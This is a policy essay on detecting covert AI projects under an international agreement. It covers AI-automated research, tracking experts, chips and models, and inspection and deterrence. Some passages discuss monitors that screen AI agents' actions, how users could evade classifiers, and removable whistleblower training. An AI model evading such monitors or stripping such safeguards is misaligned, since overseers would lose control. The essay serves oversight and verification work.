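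Anthropic has created an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

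Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

People still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, so Anthropic couldn't necessarily do without 26 per cent of its researchers. The scale also has sharp steps, so a modest improvement could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4 at once.

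According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from Slack messages and other internal records and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. A model might overrate Claude's contribution, and written records probably miss some of the thinking that people do. The increase seems too large to be entirely a rating error, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

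OpenAI claimed on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set this goal and assessed its own success. It also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities.

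The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

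Success varies widely by task. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broad and may overlap.

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
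| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The last row matters for a covert project trying to replace people with agents. Agents are finished models, so the project would need software to run them on its own chips. An engineer who can write that software would still be valuable to the project and worth tracking.

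OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day as the November report. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the model. Infobae reports that post-training and safety researchers credited people with every idea they named, but some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

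### What agents still do badly

These companies want to sell agents, so outside tests are valuable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra chips for experiments. Those researchers then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

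The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

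Two papers are a small sample, and the authors who graded the work knew an agent had written it. They may also have preferred their own approach. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went about as badly, but both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The study is therefore good evidence that agents lacked research judgement in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about current agents.

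Measures of overall progress also give reason for caution. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. At OpenAI, agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. But according to the Russian article, model capabilities on OpenAI's version of an Epoch AI index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Heavy use of agents is so recent that much of its effect may not have appeared yet.

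Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmark tests. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to show that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts implied, and that the gap widened between June and October. He makes a fair case against expecting fully automated research next year. But progress can fall short of a very fast forecast and still be fast, and success on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

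Agents could also help a covert project without speeding up research, if they let fewer people do the same work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If this hypothetical answer is roughly right, 90 people with agents could match 150 without them. With the same assumed leak rate, the chance of a leak over three years would fall from 36 to 24 per cent.

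Those 90 people would probably include a larger share of experienced researchers than the original 150. If agents do the engineering but lack judgement, the project mainly needs people who know which ideas deserve a large experiment, and the small group of experienced researchers who can do this are also the easiest to list. For a while, partial automation could therefore make a short register of these researchers more useful, because a covert project would find it harder to manage without them. This advantage would disappear once agents acquired the judgement too, and one OpenAI researcher told the company that he had no confidence in people keeping their lead in judgement for long.

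### Who remains when agents do the research

Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI systems become good enough to do it, after which it needs only compute. Models are also trivial to copy and much harder to detect than people. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force.

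A year earlier, Baker and colleagues argued that a project might still involve some people even if companies could fully automate their AI engineers. It would still have leaders, people to build and maintain its data centres, and perhaps people to oversee the AI systems. I think both arguments are right, because Scher describes the research, while Baker and colleagues describe the whole organisation.

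But the people who remain are poor candidates for a register of AI experts. Those who build and maintain data centres may have no AI skills. The project's leaders would know about the breach, but their government would have picked them partly for their loyalty.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If a covert project needed only 15 technical staff, the chance that any of them would leak within three years would be about 4 per cent, at the leak rate assumed above. The project could recruit each of them from a different team, so a search for groups of missing colleagues would find nothing.

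Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. States could require companies to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. A government could remove this training or never include it, but someone would have to do that, and they might talk. The behaviour would also have to survive in a model that its owner controls completely, so I wouldn't count on it against a capable state.

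A register should therefore change as agents improve. For now it should keep focusing on people with pretraining or cluster experience, and add people who have built the systems that run finished models. Data specialists and evaluators could get lighter checks if agents take over their work. Inspectors should also add the few employees who can copy the files of the most capable models, since a covert project might recruit one of them to get a model instead of recruiting a hundred people to build one.

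Data-centre workers are too numerous to track individually, and most will never work on a secret site. Inspectors could instead track the specialist companies that design large power and cooling systems, and ask what each one is building. If AI agents eventually do nearly all the research, inspectors would learn more from these companies than from a list of former AI researchers.

### Tracking capable models instead

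Scher observes that a project would generally need unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model to automate restricted research secretly. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model. If a few good models can replace thousands of experts, it makes sense to ask who has the models.

One option is to prevent companies from making models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. But developers can't yet establish the most a model could do, so a model might pass the test and then do much better after further training.

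This option also comes rather late, since people can already pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra. But renting a model from a declared company leaves records with that company, which could look for customers using the model for restricted research, so a government that wanted secrecy would prefer a private copy.

States could try to stop model weights from spreading by improving companies' security and discouraging public releases. Scher concedes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced government. The United States and China also have capable AI companies, and the draft treaty would let those companies keep running existing models, so neither government would need to steal them. Controlling access to models is therefore more promising against private groups and smaller states than against the countries that matter most in this agreement.

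Inspectors could also allow monitored chips to run only approved models, or use automated classifiers to look for restricted research in users' instructions and the models' answers. But users could disguise the research, and Scher notes that similar technical locks on films and music have a poor record.

A ban on a few named models would probably just move the work to other models. After OpenAI tightened security on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI reports that researchers used more chips for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

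Automation does help inspectors at declared organisations in one way, because they can record everything an AI agent does. Human researchers would find such recording intolerable, and their thoughts can't be recorded at all. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system checked every action its agents proposed on its most-used internal platform in August, more than a billion decisions in total, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate check of completed work sent about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour and runs it itself, so inspectors would need a version that looks for restricted research and that the company can't switch off.

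None of this monitoring covers secret chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so agents could work at a site that is relatively easy to hide. They would still compete with experiments for the site's chips. OpenAI's staff would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their agents, which suggests that agents are worth the compute they use. But a project with few chips might have many automated researchers waiting to test their ideas. Scher says nobody has publicly established how severe this bottleneck is. If it is severe, finding hidden chips becomes even more important as the number of experts falls.

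### Will chip factories need people for longer?

AI agents would probably reduce the need for experts less in chipmaking than in AI research, although nobody seems to have published an index for chip factories like Anthropic's for AI research. An agent can test a change to a program in minutes, but an advanced wafer takes about three months to make, and testing a better idea for one of its thousand steps still means waiting for the machines. People also have to install and repair those machines and deal with contaminated parts or a failing light source.

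Chip design is easier to automate because designers do most of it in software. This strengthens the earlier case for leaving most designers off the register. Even a change to an existing design would be hard to keep secret in a normal factory. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people would by default know about such a change, because it requires several approvals and the factory tests the chips for anomalies. A government could shorten those procedures in a secret factory, but it would then be more likely to miss an expensive mistake.

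AI agents could still reduce the number of process engineers needed by finding the causes of low yields, especially as companies digitise what their experienced staff know. I expect this to happen more slowly than in AI research, because the agents would need measurements from the factory and people or robots to carry out their instructions. Process and lithography engineers should therefore stay on the register after inspectors have stopped tracking many AI researchers. However, tracking these engineers would do little to expose a government that had hidden enough chips before the agreement, since it wouldn't need a secret factory.

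## How far these measures raise the chance of detection

A covert project needs chips, electricity, a building and money as well as people. Inspectors can search for all of these, and evidence about people is most useful when it points to the same site as the other evidence.

### What the other searches can find

Wasil and colleagues describe several ways a state can search for covert projects without the suspect's permission. Commercial satellites show details less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared sensors detect the heat chips give off. Analysts who know a building's electricity use can estimate roughly how much computing it does. Customs records might show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could flag large payments to chip suppliers.

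A government can evade each of these detection methods. It could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power station. It could also pay through shell companies and use domestic chips that never cross a border. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

Physical searches are much better at finding large sites than small ones. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would use about 700 megawatts, as much as a city. Ten thousand would use 14 megawatts, as much as a large factory. The draft treaty lets anyone keep sixteen unmonitored, and these would use only about as much power as a restaurant kitchen, so satellites would not find them.

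Evidence about people can help inspectors choose between sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power and heat data leave 40 unexplained sites in a country and that one of them is covert, so each has a 2.5 per cent chance of being it. Inspectors then learn that several missing experts have been travelling to a town beside one site. If a covert site would produce this sign half the time and an ordinary site 5 per cent of the time, the chance for that site rises to 20 per cent. A second sign with the same rates, such as a suspicious payment, would raise it to 72 per cent.

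Like the register's warning signs, these measures may not be independent, because a chip start-up opening a new campus would bring experts, electricity demand and odd payments to the same town at once.

Inspectors could also catch a covert team that borrowed monitored chips. MIRI explains that anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show the code to inspectors, who would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unapproved method would be a sign of restricted research, and the inspectors would know whose name the job was run under.

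### How much personnel measures add

In another invented example, chip tracking combined with satellite and power data has a 30 per cent chance of finding a covert project in any year, while personnel measures have a 20 per cent chance.

If chip tracking and personnel measures detect projects independently, a project escapes both in a given year with probability 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so the chance of finding it is 44 per cent. Over three years that chance rises to about 82 per cent (1 − 0.56³), compared with about 66 per cent for chip tracking alone. Adding personnel measures would therefore nearly halve the share of projects that go undetected for three years, from about 34 to 18 per cent.

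But if personnel measures catch only projects that chip tracking would have caught anyway, the three-year chance of detection stays at 66 per cent.

Whether expert tracking misses a covert project is largely independent of whether chip tracking or satellites miss it, at least for a project with hundreds of staff. Chip tracking is likely to fail mainly because of bad records, such as when smugglers resell chips before anyone registers them. Colleagues can still notice an engineer's disappearance when chip records are bad. Recruitment also starts before the chips are running, when satellites can detect little.

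But a government that is good at hiding chips is probably also good at choosing loyal staff. Suppose this halves the success of personnel measures against the projects that chip tracking misses, from 20 to 10 per cent a year. The chance of detection over three years is then 75 per cent, which seems a more sensible guess than either extreme.

All these figures also assume that a project that goes undetected in its first year is no harder to find in its second, which is probably wrong. Suppose half of covert projects are careless and have an 80 per cent chance of detection each year, while the other half are careful and have an 8 per cent chance. The average in the first year is still 44 per cent, but inspectors would find only 61 per cent of projects within three years, because nearly all the projects still undetected would be careful ones.

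### What a quiet year is worth

If inspectors search properly and find nothing, they should become less suspicious. Let *s* be the probability they gave to a covert project at the start, and *q* the chance that such a project escapes for a year. After *t* quiet years, assuming no false alarms, the probability is:

*s* × *q*^*t* / (*s* × *q*^*t* + 1 − *s*)

If a rival's suspicion starts at 10 per cent and the measures are independent, one year in which they find nothing lowers it to about 6 per cent, and three such years lower it to about 2 per cent. The table also includes a more distrustful rival, whose suspicion starts at 50 per cent.

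| Starting suspicion | Methods | After one quiet year | After three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chip tracking alone | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | Chips and people | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | Chip tracking alone | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | Chips and people | 36% | 15% |

Personnel measures add little to the chance of detection after one year but make a useful difference after three. But a government that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that its rival was cheating would still see a chance of about one in seven, which may be too high for it to keep its own laboratories closed.

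A year without a detection is much weaker evidence that there is no covert project if the search is worse than inspectors believe. If the true annual chance of detection were 10 per cent instead of 44, three such years should lower inspectors' suspicion only from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Past years without a detection also give inspectors almost no evidence about a project that started last month.

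States could test the search by hiding practice projects. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which people play the cheating side, and states could go further by having volunteers go into hiding with a few hundred chips. The results would be imprecise. If inspectors found four out of 20 practice projects in a year, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 per cent.

### How many chips a state could hide

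Published estimates focus more on how many chips a state could hide than on how soon someone would notice them. They usually give the number in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

In MIRI's response to the objection about cheating, a researcher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, but says that nobody knows. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors keep looking, though he knows of no good estimate of how fast chips wear out.

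In *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. The team modelled a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimated that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

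Most evidence about people is too ambiguous to count as "unambiguous evidence." Still, a group of missing engineers might make American officials suspicious long before anyone could prove that chips were missing.

According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the scenario, buyers can't account for about 1 per cent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Analysts find half of these chips in data centres that they identify from satellite images. Both governments then offer money and amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. These events reflect what the scenario's team thinks is plausible and aren't evidence that they would happen. The scenario treats 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001 per cent of the world's total, so the chips that analysts don't find, about 0.5 per cent, would be equivalent to about 1.4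 million H100s.

In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. They say a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

Smuggling cases provide the best evidence of how many chips have already escaped control. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents sent to China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch AI estimates the full total at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock.

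That median is above the top of MIRI's range. The two numbers measure different things, because many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them after an agreement. But American officials lost track of several hundred thousand chips while trying to stop smuggling, so 10,000 looks optimistic.

Nuclear inspectors at least have a target detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how often secret weapons programmes escape notice, and assumes that inspectors detect about 90 per cent of significant diversions, in line with IAEA standards. It multiplies the rate at which states start such programmes by the chance of missing one, then adds up the results over time. The paper calls this total a probability, but it is an expected number of missed programmes. With one attempt a year and a 10 per cent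 miss rate, the total would reach two after twenty years, and a probability cannot exceed one.

The 90 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because it is a goal for inspectors who measure nuclear material and usually start with a declared quantity. Nobody can count a country's AI researchers precisely enough to notice that 100 are missing.

### Would detection come in time?

Finding a project after it has succeeded is of little use. How long a project needs to succeed depends partly on how many chips it has hidden. This table covers MIRI's range and assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed.

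| Size of one training run | With 10,000 H100s | With 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the draft treaty's ban threshold) | 3 days | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 9–10 months | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 2 months |

A project with even the smallest hidden stock of chips could break the treaty's main limit in a few days. With the largest, it could train a model a thousand times over the limit in two months. Training time would hardly constrain such a project, so inspectors would have to find it while it recruited people, installed chips and ran experiments, which would take much longer.

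The main disagreement is about how long that period lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute by a factor of ten would slow AI's rapid self-improvement by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Hamamoto reports that the team expects an all-out race to go from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over in about a year. A project with a tenth of the compute would then need about six years. If the same ratio held for another tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would need about 36 years.

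Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports a less extreme result. The team calculated that a project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors couldn't trace would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

MIRI is less confident that a shortage of chips would slow research so much, because many past innovations needed few chips. Under its proposed halt, even a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else, because other projects would have stopped advancing. Plan A mostly avoids this problem because the declared projects keep improving, with far more chips than a covert project has.

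Personnel measures matter most if a project takes a few years. The next table uses the invented detection rates and assumes independence.

| Time the project needs | Found in time by chip tracking alone | Found in time by chips and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 44% |
| 2 years | 51% | 69% |
| 3 years | 66% | 82% |
| 10 years | 97% | 99.7% |

Personnel measures would shorten the median time to detection from about 23 months to 14, which is valuable only if a covert project needs longer than 14 months. If the project needs ten years, chip tracking will almost certainly find it without much help, but if it needs only one, it will probably finish before anyone notices, even with both methods.

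MIRI mentions that international authorities could learn how long a covert project might need by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as they think a cheat could have hidden. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, since the authorities would be deliberately building what the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Three kinds of project

The 30 and 20 per cent rates are meant for a project with several hundred people and thousands of chips. Other projects would be easier or harder to find. The annual rates below are also invented, and the last column again assumes independence.

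| Project | Physical searches, per year | Personnel measures, per year | Physical searches over three years | Both over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several hundred people with thousands of chips | 30% | 20% | 66% | 82% |
| A few dozen people with sixteen chips | 2% | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| A secret chip plant | 50% | 30% | 88% | 96% |

Personnel measures raise the chance of detection most when a project has several hundred people. A project that size is big enough to need experienced staff from known employers, and some of those staff will have worked together before. It may also be small enough to hide in a single well-disguised building.

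Personnel measures raise the chance of finding a group of a few dozen people to only 17 per cent, nearly triple the chance without them. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, as assumed, the leak formula gives a group of 30 a 9 per cent chance of a leak in three years. Inspectors would do better to wait for the group to look for more chips, which it would need to train a frontier model.

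A secret chip plant is easier to detect from its machines and deliveries than from its staff, so the main benefit of tracking process engineers would be earlier warning. Inspectors also have more than three years to find a plant, because it takes years to build and get working.

### From suspicion to inspection

If the register shows that a pretraining lead and four of her colleagues have gone missing, inspectors should begin by requesting clarification, which takes little effort and can be done without accusing anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer such a request from another member. An AI agreement could set the same deadline for providing documents and a shorter one for saying where the five people are.

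If the state's answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors would ask to interview the five people. An honest state can usually settle the matter by making them available. A cheating state can do this too, but it has to interrupt their work and trust them to stick to the cover story. The random-sample example showed that inspectors gain most from choosing whom to interview, and in this case they would already know whom to choose.

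The next step is a challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand entry to a site that the state hasn't declared. Scher and colleagues list these inspections among the ways to locate hidden chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Three-quarters of the Executive Council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours. The state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108.

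A few dozen researchers could leave with their laptops long before the 108 hours were up. Ten thousand H100s would be much harder to move. Their servers alone would weigh around 160 tonnes, and the transformers and cooling pipes would stay behind. An AI agreement should still allow less than 108 hours, and satellites should monitor the gates for lorries from the moment of the request.

A state requesting a challenge inspection has to name a site, and a list of missing people doesn't identify one, so the state needs to combine the list with other evidence first. Stronger evidence also reduces the political risk of a request, because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Even a successful inspection may expose a spy. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, although several had publicly accused others of cheating.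 An AI agreement could make inspections more routine by giving each side a fixed number to use every year without stating a reason.

### Why missing people rarely justify penalties

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition could disrupt the work directly, which MIRI's researcher says could go as far as destroying AI infrastructure.

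Evidence about people alone should almost never lead to a military strike, because, as the false-alarm example showed, most experts who look suspicious are innocent. Even when power data, travel and payments all pointed to the same site, the probability that it housed a covert project reached only 72 per cent, so more than one in four such sites would be innocent. That probability is ample reason to inspect a site but far too low to justify attacking it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning against acting on scientists' lack of cooperation and the word of an informant whom nobody had checked.

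The accuser might also have to keep its evidence secret to protect a source. It would then have to ask other states to trust an intelligence agency's word and support sanctions that would cost their own companies money.

An insider can sometimes provide much more, such as the site's location, photographs of the chips or a list of serial numbers. Inspectors could check these, and penalties would then be based on what they found. Moderate penalties could also be justified without an inspection. If a state refused for months to say where five named people were, and then refused entry to the one site they seemed to visit, sanctions for those refusals would be reasonable even if nobody had proved that a project existed.

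### Deterrence and delay

Personnel measures could be worthwhile even if they never detected a covert project, because they might discourage a government from starting one or slow down a project already under way.

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which makes failure expensive. In a simple model, a government gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *P* if someone catches it first. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating pays on average only when:

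*G* / *P* > *d* / (1 − *d*)

At a 66 per cent chance of detection, the prize must be about twice the penalty for cheating to be worthwhile. At 75 per cent it must be three times the penalty, and at 82 per cent nearly five times. A modest increase in detection can therefore greatly reduce the temptation to cheat, provided the rate was already fairly high.

These measures deter a government only if it knows it might be caught, though. A secret source inside a ministry improves detection but deters nobody. Publicly announced interviews, rewards and registers are better for deterrence, even if they also show a cheating government what to avoid.

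Penalties must also be believable. MIRI expects leaders who fear extinction to treat the destruction of a rival's AI infrastructure as a credible option. That threat might be believable against a small country, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. The threat is therefore least believable against the two governments most able to run a covert project.

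Plan A, as Hamamoto describes it, addresses this by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side could quickly deprive the other of those chips without attacking its homeland. A government that cheated with 1 per cent of its chips would therefore risk losing most of the rest. The logic is sound, though it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to this.

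Personnel measures can raise the chance of detection by delaying a project, with no penalty needed. To avoid these measures, a government would have to pass over well-known experts, recruit from many different teams and tell each person very little. If these precautions stretched a three-year project to four years, the chance of chip tracking alone finding it in time would rise from 66 to 76 per cent, even if the personnel measures detected nothing themselves.
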